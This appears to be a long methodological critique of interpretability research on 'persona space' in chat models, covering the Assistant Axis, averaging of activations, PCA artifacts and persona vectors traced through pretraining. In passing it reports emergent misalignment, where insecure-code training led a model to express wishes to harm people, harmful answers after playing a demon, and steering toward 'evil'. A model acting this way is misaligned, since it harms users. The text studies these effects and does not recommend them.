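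The variance would be much smaller with a single vector per role, averaged over all its responses. A role in which 18% of the responses mention being an AI would lie 18% of the way along the line. If that percentage ranged evenly from 0 to 36 across roles, with a mean of 18, the variance would be $(0.36D)^2/12$, or about $0.011D^2$. Using two vectors per role makes it more than twenty times larger. Even if the percentage ranged evenly from 0 to 100, using two vectors would roughly triple the variance in Gemma and Qwen.

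The grades also vary with the kind of role. Lu's team noticed that models usually took on roles such as lawyer or debugger while still identifying as an AI. When the researchers asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it named the Alibaba lab that developed it. Fantastical characters presumably produce fewer answers like that. PC1 could then combine how sober a character is with whether the model identifies as an AI, and the result would look very much like closeness to the assistant.

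How much of PC1 this explains depends on $D$, which Lu's team do not report. $D$ could be small if a response that mentions being an AI does so in only one sentence out of ten.

There are also good reasons to doubt that doubling alone created the axis. If PC1 reflected only whether the model identifies itself as an AI, a fully played reviewer and a fully played ghost would sit close together, and the roles at the two ends would not differ so much. The trait analysis is better evidence, because it used one vector per trait, with no doubling, and still produced a similar first component. Llama also needed the most components in the trait analysis, so its more dispersed role space probably doesn't result from its having fewer doubled roles.

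The contrast vector is of limited help in checking PC1, because both may contain the difference between admitting to being an AI and not admitting it. Lu's team built the vector from fully played roles only, so no role counts twice, and it still lies close to PC1. But the judge selected the fully played responses partly for not mentioning AI, while the default assistant, at the other end of the contrast, is free to mention it. Some of the agreement between the vector and PC1 could come from this difference.

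If the judge sorts responses by whether the model admits to being an AI, and the analysis then gives both groups similar weight, it is unsurprising that this difference ranks among the top components. This is a problem for the claim about rank, even though admitting to being an AI does seem to be part of what closeness to the assistant means, since the assistant is an AI.

To settle most of this, one could average the activations from all 1,200 responses for each role, whatever their grade, and rerun the component analysis on the resulting 275 vectors. If the default assistant still lies at the edge of PC1, with the same roles at either end, the doubling was harmless. Lu's team have published their code, and anyone with the stored activations could run this test without generating new text.

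Two follow-up studies come close to this rerun. Qin and colleagues analysed Qwen3-32B with one unfiltered vector per role, but used their own 75 roles. Yoo's team removed the filter for 30 of the original roles, but recomputed only the contrast vector. In a full rerun, PC1 would most likely keep its general character and account for less of the variance, though the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

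### Different wordings and stricter filters

Qin's team offer some reassurance about prompts and filters in general. Their social levels stayed in order under all five templates, which were deliberately different in style: a plain assignment of the role, a request to role-play, a prompt about worldview and priorities, a first-person prompt about scale and time horizon, and one about authenticity and constraints. On prompts the team had not used to build the axis, the rank correlation between levels and positions was 0.947 in Qwen3-8B and 0.940 in Llama 3.1 8B. Stricter grading also made little difference. In Llama, the correlation was 0.946 both with all responses and with only grades 2 and 3, and 0.950 with grade 3 alone.

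So an attribute that the model separates clearly can survive a fair amount of rewording and filtering. But the order of the roles is a lenient test, because two very different directions can put the same roles in the same order. In Qwen3-8B, Qin's team also built an axis from activations at the end of the role prompt, before the model had written anything. This axis ordered the roles well, yet its cosine similarity with the axis from the responses was only 0.160, an angle of about 81 degrees. Each role also had a single vector at every filter setting, so these checks provide no evidence about the doubling.

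All five styles are also instructions to a chat model, which developers have trained to carry out instructions as an assistant.

### A separate persona or the assistant acting

When a chat model answers as a ghost, the ghost may have replaced the assistant, or the assistant may be playing a ghost. If the assistant is playing a role, each role vector represents the assistant plus a performance, and it would be unsurprising to find the default assistant at the end of the axis that corresponds to no performance.

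In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov and colleagues looked for traces of the assistant in Gemma 3 4B while the model answered as itself (7,500 samples), played one of four personas (30,000 samples), or wrote a story with characters (5,000 samples). The personas were Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and a dog called Poppy. The team broke down the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise, such as childlike speech or offers of help.

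A feature can also track the literal wording of a prompt. Every persona prompt began with "You are", so a feature that was active in all the role-play samples might have been responding to those two words. To check this, the team changed the opening to "You're" or "Respond as". For stories, they changed the instruction and then, as a tougher test, gave the model the opening of a story to continue without any instruction. They kept features that stayed active in at least 40% of samples under each variation. Some story features met this threshold with the new instruction but not with the continuation. These features, which the team analysed separately, made up about 60% of all the features found only in stories, so much of what set stories apart was related to starting one on request.

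Lu's team describe no comparable test, and their design has a similar weakness. Every role has a prompt that assigns a character, but the default assistant has no such prompt. A feature for "someone has assigned me a character" would be common to all the roles, so centring would mostly remove it from PC1. It would remain in the contrast vector, which compares the roles with the default.

Danilov's team found that many of the assistant's features stayed active when the model played a persona. Features for the assistant's typical behaviour, such as offering help, were active in 82% of assistant samples on average and in 57% of role-play samples. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including the dog. A feature tied to being Gemma, Google's language model, was active in 11% to 68% of samples,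 depending on the persona. In stories, all but one of the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. The team found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

The task may explain part of the contrast with stories. The assistant and the personas mostly received the same emotional messages from a user, while the story prompts contained nobody to comfort. This could account for the missing comfort feature, but it accounts less well for the missing identity features. Four personas and 50-token responses are also limited evidence for a claim about role-play in general. Danilov and colleagues leave open whether a persona is an altered form of the assistant, a distinct speaker built from shared parts, or something in between.

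They also found two early features that seem to switch the model from detached to immersed writing. Both were active in fewer than 8% of assistant samples. One was active in more than 90% of samples for every persona, and the other in at least 97% for Jamy, the robot and Poppy but only 45% for Jane, the persona whose style is closest to the assistant's. This gives some support to the Assistant Axis, since it suggests that models represent how far they have moved from the assistant persona. It also suggests a narrower reading of PC1, as a measure of how much acting a role requires. Such an axis could be the first component across prompted roles and still reveal little about how the model represents the ghost in a story it writes or reads.

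### Prompts in other languages

Lu's team wrote all their prompts in English. Yoo and colleagues translated theirs into 30 other languages with GPT-5.6 Sol and built a separate Assistant Axis in each, using only fully played roles. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, at layer 32, and repeated the main comparisons in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each contrast compares text in the same language, so the features that mark it as Swahili or Spanish should largely cancel out.

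The axis varies with language. Two English runs produced axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the translated versions had a mean similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains only some of this difference, since two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. In all three models, languages with a larger share of web text tended to have axes closer to the English one.

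The filter could have skewed this result too, because the judge gave the top grade to 82% of Qwen's responses in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. When the team dropped the filter and averaged all the responses for each role, the rank correlation between web share and similarity to English stayed at 0.774. Translation quality is harder to rule out, because no native speakers checked the prompts.

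The Chinese axis is an outlier, even though Chinese has plenty of web text and a Chinese company developed Qwen. Its cosine similarity with the English axis was only 0.62. Its average similarity to the other 29 non-English axes was 0.509, while those 29 averaged 0.785 with one another. Yoo's team suggest that the assistant may have an extra component of rule-following in Chinese, perhaps connected with political censorship. Their evidence is thin, because the words they found associated with the assistant end of the Chinese axis included both "adherence" and a word for "erotic".

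Even 0.378 is far above chance in a space of this size, so the axes have something in common. But Lu's team derived its published direction from English prompts, and Yoo's team compared only contrast vectors. It is an open question whether PC1 would separate the assistant from other characters in Chinese or Swahili.

### Other ways to bring out a character

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they elicit roles imperfectly, and suggest prefilled text and longer conversations as alternatives. Each of these would bring out a different set of characters, so using them would do more than check the same map.

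With prefilled text, the researcher writes the first few words and the model continues. Lu's team did this in a steering experiment with base models, which don't follow instructions. They used openings such as "My job is to" and sorted the completions by who seemed to be speaking. This method doesn't assign a character, so no assistant has to act one, and the mix of speakers comes from the model's training text instead of a role list. The opening still limits which speakers appear, since "My job is to" will produce many therapists and consultants but very few ghosts.

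Long conversations can bring out characters that no one assigned. Lu's team ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user and no system prompt for the model under study. Coding kept all three models close to the assistant, while therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them away from it. In a small pilot, Danilov's team compared 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations over ten turns. In the emotional ones, Gemma's immersion feature was active from the first reply, while a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B started at zero and reached the level of an assigned persona by the fourth turn. The persona-space studies record only first replies, so they would have missed this change in Llama.

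The most drastic option is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples, until it writes as a bard without being instructed to. Researchers could then test whether the assistant's features are still active. But fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters, so the activations of the bard and the assistant would come from two different networks. Training 275 versions of a 70B model would also cost far more than writing 275 sets of prompts.

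Researchers could learn something from a smaller comparison that elicits the same 20 characters in three ways (by system prompt, in a story and over a ten-turn conversation) and runs the principal component analysis separately for each. If the default assistant lies at the end of PC1 only when system prompts assign the roles, the axis describes how the assistant takes on a role.

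## Averaging activations: separating the persona from the text

Whatever method researchers use to elicit a character, they average the model's activations over the character's answers to get a single role vector. The average captures whatever the answers have in common, including vocabulary. A pirate's answers contain many pirate words, so the pirate vector may show only that the model has been processing pirate talk, whether or not it also has something like a pirate persona. This problem is most serious for the claim that the Assistant Axis existed before any assistant training, because an important part of the evidence comes from running two versions of a model on identical text.

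### What the average removes and what it keeps

Qin and colleagues write the averaging out in two steps, first over the tokens of a response and then over the responses. Let $h_t(r,s,q)$ be the activation at token $t$ when the model answers question $q$ as role $r$ under system prompt $s$. The role vector is then

$$v_r=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{(s,q)}\frac{1}{T_{rsq}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{rsq}}h_t(r,s,q)$$

where $N_r$ is the number of responses and $T_{rsq}$ is the length of one response in tokens. Every response has the same weight, so a token in a 50-token answer counts ten times as much as a token in a 500-token answer.

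To see what survives, split the average activation of one response into four parts:

$$\bar h(r,s,q)=m+a_r+b_q+c_{rsq}$$

Here $m$ is common to all responses, $a_r$ is typical of the role, $b_q$ comes from the question, and $c_{rsq}$ is everything else, such as the wording of the system prompt and chance. If every role answers all 240 questions, the average of $b_q$ is the same for every role, so centring removes it along with $m$. The average of $c_{rsq}$ shrinks as the number of responses grows, which leaves $a_r$, the part the researchers want.

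Lu's team found that between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in 18,777 ordinary chat responses lay along the components of persona space, depending on the model. They think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Without averaging to remove that variation, differences between questions could easily obscure differences between characters.

But the cancellation works only if the roles answer the same questions. A vector that averages ten responses covers at most ten of the 240 questions, so its average of $b_q$ differs from the other vectors' averages, and centring does not remove the difference.

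Averaging also removes variation a researcher might want to keep. Suppose a model plays a pirate for the first half of each answer, at position 10 on some axis, and then lapses into plain advice at position 0. Its average is 5, the same as for a model that stays at 5 throughout. Likewise, if some system prompts produce a gentle hermit and others a bitter one, the average hermit vector lies between the two and may not match any hermit the model played.

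Anything typical of the role's text stays in $a_r$, including its word choice, tone, sentence length and answer format. If a consultant answers in numbered lists and a bard in verse, the difference between lists and verse becomes part of the difference between the consultant and the bard.

### Ten responses against 1,200

A role vector in *The Assistant Axis* could be an average of as few as ten responses or as many as 1,200. If responses are independent and scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$, the random error of an average over $n$ of them is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A vector averaged over ten responses therefore has about 11 times ($\sqrt{1200/10}$) the random error of one averaged over 1,200. Its error variance is 120 times as large, and principal component analysis ranks components by variance.

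In practice, responses under the same system prompt share its wording, and there are only five prompts. With $k$ prompts, the error variance is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_e^2$ is the rest. Suppose the prompts account for 10% of a total variance of 1. For 1,200 responses the formula gives 0.1/5 + 0.9/1200, or about 0.021. For ten responses spread over all five prompts it gives 0.1/5 + 0.9/10, or 0.11. The ratio of the random errors is then only 2.3, mainly because the large vector is much less precise than its 1,200 responses suggest. (This assumes that researchers want to know about the hermit in general, and not only about the hermit in these five prompts.)

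Random error probably does little harm to PC1, because it spreads over many directions and mostly inflates the small components. The systematic error from unequal sets of questions is more worrying, since it can shift many vectors in the same direction. *The Assistant Axis* does not report how many responses went into each vector, so readers can't tell how many vectors rest on only a few. An easy check would be to build each role vector twice, once from three of the system prompts and once from the other two, and measure how closely the two versions agree.

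### Playing a pirate or processing pirate text

The activation at a token reflects the token itself, information that attention brings in from earlier text, and what the model has computed about the next word. A system prompt can therefore affect the activations in two ways. Later tokens can draw on the prompt directly, which is the closest equivalent to holding a persona in mind. The prompt also changes the words the model writes, and those words affect the activations that follow.

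Suppose a user pastes in a pirate's monologue and asks a chat model to correct the spelling. The activations over the monologue would probably resemble the pirate role vector, even though the model is working as an ordinary assistant.

The distinction between playing a persona and recognising its text matters in practice. A developer who monitors a chatbot with the Assistant Axis wants an alarm when the model's character changes, but not whenever a user asks for help with a poem. Still, the two may overlap considerably. Identifying the speaker helps a language model predict the next word, so recognising a text as a pirate's may be a large part of playing a pirate.

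In *The Assistant Axis*, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models that had just played the demon gave harmful answers to a follow-up question more often. The two characters have opposite morals but presumably talk in a similar, rather grand way. An axis that tracked register would put them close together, but so would one that measured only distance from the assistant.

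### Identical text after every role prompt

The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to change the role and keep the answer fixed. Qin and colleagues did this for their 75 social roles, whose main axis was social scale. They paired each role with five prompts and 48 questions, which makes 18,000 inputs per model. Instead of letting the model write a new answer to each input, they inserted one it had given earlier as the default assistant, cut off at 256 tokens. Each question therefore had the same answer for every role, including the worried parent and the central bank governor.

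The team then averaged the activations over this shared answer and rebuilt the axis. The rank correlation between a role's level and its position was 0.934 in Qwen3-8B and 0.964 in Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as when the roles wrote their own answers (0.947 and 0.946). So the ordering does not require the roles' own words.

The test is limited because the role prompt, with its hints about scale, is still in the context, so the activations could reflect the prompt's wording instead of the answer's. Also, as the team's permutation test showed, an axis built from labels will often put 75 roles in roughly the right order anyway.

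In a second, stricter experiment, the team wrote 160 matched prompts covering eight domains, such as housing and education, at five levels of scale. In education, the levels run from one learner to a national authority, in sentences of nearly the same form. Each combination of domain and level came in four versions, with or without an instruction to sound concerned and with or without an instruction to use formal policy language. The team paired each prompt with 24 questions, which gave 3,840 observations per model at every position in the text. They built the axis from seven domains and tested it on the eighth.

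On average, the rank correlation in the held-out domain was 0.925 in Qwen and 1.000 in Llama during the identical answers, so the levels still came out in nearly perfect order. But the team also measured how much of the variation the levels explained, using a partial $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}}=\frac{SSE_{\text{without scale}}-SSE_{\text{with scale}}}{SSE_{\text{without scale}}}$$

$SSE$ is a regression's sum of squared errors. A regression on tone, formality and domain leaves some error, and the formula gives the share of that error removed by adding scale.

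| Where the team took the activation | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the role prompt | 0.937 | 0.743 |
| Last token of the question | 0.553 | 0.381 |
| Just before the answer | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Average over the identical answer | 0.036 | 0.153 |

Scale explains most of the remaining variation at the end of the role prompt, but during the answer it explains 3.6% in Qwen and 15.3% in Llama.

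Part of this apparent collapse comes from how the regression treats the questions. Each question has its own shared answer, and the regression has no term for the question, so the differences between the 24 texts count as unexplained variation. The end of the role prompt comes before the question, so the activations there don't have this variation. The figures for the last token of the question support this explanation. In Qwen, the effect of scale is as large there as at the role prompt (3.18 against 3.14 per standard deviation of level), but the partial $R^2$ is much lower, presumably because the questions end in different words.

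A role vector averages over questions, which would remove much of this variation. The low figures are therefore less of a problem for maps of persona space than for attempts to identify a persona from a single response, where the text can easily affect the activations more than the role does.

The effect of scale is weaker during the identical answer, though, falling to about a third of its value at the role prompt in both models (from 3.14 to 0.98 in Qwen, and from 0.70 to 0.25 in Llama). The axis also responds to style. In Qwen, the instruction to use formal language moved a mid-level role by 1.45 during the identical answer, about half the distance between an individual and a national authority. In Llama, it moved the role by about 60% of that distance. The words of the answer were the same in every case, so these shifts came from the prompts and reflected both scale and formality.

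The direction also depends on the position, since the cosine similarity between Qwen's role-prompt axis and its response axis was only 0.160. Qin's team report no cosine similarity for the axis from the identical answers. That figure would be the most useful one here because it would show how much of the original direction remains without the roles' own words.

The team also tried to separate wording from scale by statistics alone, with less success. In a regression on the original answers that included measures based on word lists, scale had no significant effect (p = 0.23). They treat this as a negative result and rely on the identical-text experiments.

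For the Assistant Axis, the equivalent test would place the prompts for all 275 characters before the same answers. With five prompts per character and 48 questions, this would require 66,000 inputs but no text generation. If PC1 still ran from bards to consultants, with the default assistant at the consultant end, differences in the answers' vocabulary could not explain the pattern.

### Base Gemma and the instruct model's answers

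Lu's team also ran the reverse comparison, keeping the text the same and changing the model, to find out whether persona space exists before a model learns to be an assistant. They used Gemma 2 27B, the only one of their three main models with an openly available base version. They fed base Gemma the responses that instruct Gemma had written in all its roles, recorded the activations and repeated the rest of the procedure.

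For every role, the vectors from the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The top three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the default assistant again lay at one end of PC1. Lu's team conclude that the axes are probably already present in base models, which inherit them from the pre-training text.

Much of this agreement could come from the shared text. Base Gemma processed responses that instruct Gemma had written as a ghost or an engineer, so the differences between the personas were already in the text. Any model that handles English well will represent a gloomy monologue differently from a list of design requirements. Instruct Gemma is also base Gemma after further training, so the two should compute similar activations on the same tokens, whether or not the text contains personas.

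The figure of 0.99 may be especially uninformative. If it refers to the vectors before centring, each of them still contains the part $m$ that all responses share. Suppose this common part has length 100 and the part specific to each role has length 10, at right angles to the common part and to the specific parts of other roles. The cosine similarity between two different roles is then

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+10^2}\approx 0.990$$

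On these numbers, a ghost and an accountant in the same model would be as similar as the two versions of the ghost. To interpret the published figure, readers would need either the similarity between different roles or the same comparison after centring.

The components are better evidence, because the analysis centres the data first. A cosine similarity of 0.93 means an angle of about 22 degrees, and 0.83 means about 34. But these figures also lack a baseline. The team could feed both versions of Gemma encyclopedia articles on 275 topics and compare the leading components. If those also agreed at around 0.93, the agreement on personas would reflect the general similarity of the two networks.

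Base Gemma separates the same texts along nearly the same direction, which is evidence against the idea that post-training created it from nothing. It is still unclear whether base Gemma's own characters would differ mainly along that direction.

The published lists of roles for this comparison also seem to be mislabelled. The lists for "base" Gemma are identical, on all three components, to those for instruct Gemma in the main results. Most likely, someone swapped the two column headings. If so, instruct Gemma's PC1 runs from bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet and romantic to engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner and forecaster. The lists quoted earlier for Gemma, with wind and wraith at one end and planner and detective at the other, would then belong to the base model.

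The swap doesn't affect the cosine similarities. But whichever way the labels are assigned, the two versions share only three of the ten most extreme roles on each component. Components that Lu's team describe as "nearly identical" can still differ visibly in their most extreme roles.

### Steering base models

A second experiment in *The Assistant Axis* avoids the shared text by having base models generate their own. The team added the contrast vector from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of the corresponding base models. The models continued either "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then summarised and sorted the completions.

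Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The models differed in which descriptions became rarer, such as outgoing and anxious in Gemma and creative and curious in Llama. Lu's team infer that the axis mainly builds on helpful human characters from pre-training, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

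Even before post-training, the direction changes what a base model writes in a way that fits its proposed meaning. This is better evidence than the comparison on shared text.

The steering experiment doesn't fully answer the objection about text. If the vector encoded only a sober, obliging style, adding it would still produce more consultants and fewer mystics, because consultants write in that style. The vector also came from the instruct models, so the experiment can't show that it is a main axis in base models. The results therefore support an early origin for the contrast vector but provide no evidence about the rank of PC1.

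### Persona vectors during pre-training

The most independent evidence comes from a study of other traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. They looked for four directions: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

Since a base model can't take a system prompt, the team described a character in the third person and let the model continue the text. One prompt describes Alex as a man who lives to cause harm and stops after he finds a neighbour's wallet full of cash. An opposite prompt describes him as kind. A second model judged whether each continuation was coherent and showed the trait, and the persona vector is the contrast vector between the two versions of Alex. Each checkpoint wrote its own continuations, so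 nothing in the vectors came from a finished assistant.

The team could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training. Earlier checkpoints could not write coherently enough for the method, so the directions may form before that point. Adding the early vectors to the finished instruct model's activations could already push its answers towards the trait, and later vectors generally had a stronger effect. The vectors came from stories about a man called Alex but changed how a chat model answered in its own voice, which would have been less likely if they had recorded only the wording of those stories.

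The traits emerged at different points in pre-training. Evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens of text, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The results broadly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its instruct version.

The directions also changed a lot during training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pre-training, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this as the gradual refinement of one persona, because the early vectors still work. That is reasonable, but the similarity is much lower than the 0.93 between the two versions of Gemma. The difference may be partly because much more training separates the OLMo checkpoints, and it may also be because each checkpoint wrote its own text,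 whereas the two Gemmas processed the same text.

The same study has direct evidence that the kind of text strongly affects a persona vector. The team extracted three vectors for the evil trait from the final base model, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. Using a different judge model, by contrast, gave nearly the same vectors, with similarities of 0.93 or more.

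All three vectors still worked on all three kinds of text. They raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points, from 1.6 out of 100 without steering. So the three vectors share something that makes the model write more malicious text, but a large part of each one depends on the format. If the same holds for the 275 roles, a map of persona space made from stories could look quite different from one made from question-and-answer sessions with the same characters.

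None of the four traits measures closeness to the assistant, and the team used contrast vectors and did no component analysis across characters. The study makes it more plausible that the Assistant Axis has roots in pre-training, but doesn't test that idea.

### What the persona selection model takes from this

A wider theory of AI assistants draws on the answers to these questions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, developers can predict a good deal about a chatbot by asking what sort of character would behave as it does. The essay appeared on an Anthropic blog in February, and Lindsey is also an author of *The Assistant Axis*.

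The essay says that the Assistant Axis "is not created during post-training" and that the same axis exists in the pre-trained versions of the models. It calls the findings "direct evidence" that post-training selects a region of a persona space that was already there.

That claim is stronger than the experiments support. Lu's team compared components in one base model, on assistant-written text, and steered two base models with directions taken from assistants. They report no comparison with a base version for Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B. Three months later, Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote that others had hypothesised that persona representations originate in pre-training but had "not directly demonstrated" it, and offered their own vectors as the demonstration.

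The theory does not depend on the Assistant Axis, since Marks and colleagues have other grounds for it. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of person would plant flaws in someone's code. In one such case, researchers found an internal feature that drove the misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. More generally, features found in a base model tend to keep their meaning after post-training.

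The essay also warns that this evidence may be lopsided. Representations reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find them more often. The warning also applies to the base-model experiments, because looking in the base model for a direction taken from an instruct model can show what the two have in common, but little about what post-training added.

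A more direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could replace the description of Alex with descriptions of the 275 characters, let base Gemma write the continuations, and run the component analysis on that text. If the leading component lay close to instruct Gemma's PC1, Marks and colleagues would have much better support for their claim about a pre-existing persona space, because no assistant would have written any of the text.

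## What principal component analysis adds to the data and what it hides

After averaging, each character is a single point, and principal component analysis turns several hundred of these points into a short ranked list of directions. Some features of the list come from the method and would appear whatever the points represented. In the persona studies, this is a fairly small problem for the claim that a stable first component exists, but a bigger one for the claim that persona space has only a few dimensions, because the number of dimensions depends heavily on how researchers count them.

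### Centring without rescaling

Lu's team write that they standardised the role vectors, but the only step they describe is subtracting the mean. Mahadik and Skapars adopted the same step. Standardising usually also means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. Without that division, the coordinates that vary most influence the components most.

In the earlier example of 30 young adults, PC1 lay about 6 degrees from the weight axis and accounted for more than 99% of the variance. If the same people's heights and weights were each rescaled to have a variance of 1, PC1 would lie 45 degrees from that axis and account for 94%.

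Language model activations often have a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 across the roles and 5,000 others each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has a variance of 2,500, and the others together have 5,000 × 0.25, or 1,250. That coordinate accounts for two thirds of the variance, so PC1 points almost exactly along it and persona space looks nearly one-dimensional.

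The role data are probably much less extreme than this. One way to check is to square the entries of PC1, which gives values that add up to 1. If a handful of the thousands of squared entries made up most of that total, the scale of a few coordinates would largely have determined the axis. Lu's team do not report this breakdown.

Full rescaling also has a drawback, because it gives a coordinate that barely responds to the role, and so contains mostly noise, the same weight as one that responds strongly. Full rescaling suits survey data better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares 12,442 survey respondents with two models answering in their place, and standardises all 15 answers because the total variance differed between the people and the models. The three models in the Lu study multiply each activation coordinate by a learned factor before every attention and multi-layer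 perceptron step. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could apply the same factors before the component analysis, which would give each coordinate roughly the weight it has in the model's next computation.

Even centring can affect the result when the sign of a vector is arbitrary. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, each of the 385 trait directions runs between two poles, such as warm and cold, and the order of the poles is a convention. Geng and colleagues note that flipping a pair reverses its loading and leaves the geometry unchanged. That is true if the analysis doesn't subtract the mean. If it does, flipping one pair changes the mean and therefore every centred vector.

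### Components at right angles

Principal components must be perpendicular to each other, but the directions a model uses to represent character attributes need not be. Suppose a model represents "fantastical" and "theatrical" as two directions 60 degrees apart, and the roles vary equally and independently along both. PC1 then lies midway between them, 30 degrees from each, and accounts for 75% of the variance. PC2 follows the difference between the two directions and accounts for the other 25%. Neither component matches either attribute, and a researcher interpreting PC2 has to name a contrast, "more fantastical than theatrical", rather than a single attribute.

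Persona directions overlap in practice. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built contrast vectors for eight reasoning styles, such as planner, solver and verifier. Averaged over four models, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.75 between solver and verifier and 0.18 between interpreter and planner, whose vectors are much closer to perpendicular.

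The restriction mainly distorts the later components, because PC1 takes the direction of greatest variance and each later component must be at right angles to those before it. This may be one reason why Lu's team found the later components harder to describe (all three of their labels for PC3 end in a question mark). Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires and often rotate the leading components to make them easier to interpret. Some of these rotations drop the right-angle requirement. Lu's team do not describe using a rotation.

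### When two components have similar variance

If two components account for nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into each other. If the cloud of points is perfectly round, every direction has the same variance and the choice of PC1 is arbitrary.

North and colleagues, a group of climate researchers, published a rule of thumb for this in *Sampling Errors in the Estimation of Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (1982). For $n$ independent samples, the error in an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about

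$$\delta\lambda \approx \lambda\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

and the component tilts towards its neighbour by roughly this error divided by the gap between the two eigenvalues. With the 463 role vectors for Qwen 3 32B, the error is 6.6% of the eigenvalue. Suppose PC1 accounts for 30% of the variance, so that its error is about 2 percentage points. If PC2 accounts for 10%, the gap is 20 points and PC1 is uncertain by about 6 degrees. If PC2 accounts for 27%, the gap is only 3 points and the uncertainty is over 30 degrees.

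Two later studies report enough figures for a rough calculation. For the 75 social roles of Qin and colleagues, the second figure below is the largest component left after they removed the Granularity Axis. That component should be close to PC2.

| Vectors | PC1 | Next component | Error in PC1 | Approximate tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 social roles, Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 12.8% | 8.6 points | 12° |
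| 75 social roles, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 12.1% | 6.9 points | 13° |
| 385 traits, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 22% | 2.7 points | 10° |

PC1 looks reasonably stable in all three cases. For the Lu study, the published counts set only loose limits. If Gemma needs four components to reach 70% of the variance, PC1 must account for at least a quarter of that, or 17.5%. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 8.75% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. Llama's components are the most suspect because its variance is more evenly spread, which makes narrow gaps between them more likely.

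The rule also assumes independent draws, but the roles are not independent. Many characters entered the analysis twice, and others, such as the hive and the swarm, are close to duplicates. Counting only the 275 roles raises the error from 6.6% to 8.5%. If those roles carry only as much information as 100 independent characters, the error is 14%.

### Four dimensions or four hundred

A variance threshold is one way to count dimensions. Another is the participation ratio, which combines all the eigenvalues into one number:

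$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

The ratio is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1 if a single component has all the variance.

Counting the components needed to reach a variance threshold can give a very different dimensionality from the participation ratio. Suppose PC1 accounts for 50% of the variance and 50 other components account for 1% each. Reaching 70% takes 21 components and reaching 99% takes 50, while the participation ratio is 3.9. A researcher could correctly call the same data four-dimensional or fifty-dimensional, depending on the measure.

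A third measure, intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways to move from one point to its neighbours. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) estimated it for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of these personas, 1,500 came from an existing collection of professions, demographic groups and value profiles, and 500 were literary characters. Each persona answered 40 questions. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each answer and subtracted the activation produced by a neutral prompt.

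One of the two estimators infers dimension from how the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number on a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. The other estimator counts how many eigenvalues within a neighbourhood are too large to be noise. The two estimates never differed by more than two dimensions for the same model and layer.

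| Characters | Models | Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 roles | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | 70% of variance | 4, 8, 19 |
| 75 social roles | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | Participation ratio | 3.4, 4.4, 5.0, 8.6 |
| About 2,000 personas | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Intrinsic dimension | 15 to 23 |
| About 2,000 personas | Same three models | 99% of variance | 200 to 500 |

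The rows differ in characters and models as well as in measures, and the model affects the result (larger models had higher participation ratios in the Qin study). But the last two rows come from the same activations, and their results still differ by a factor of ten or more. Even the estimate of 15 to 23 may be too low, since estimators that count neighbours tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high and there are few points.

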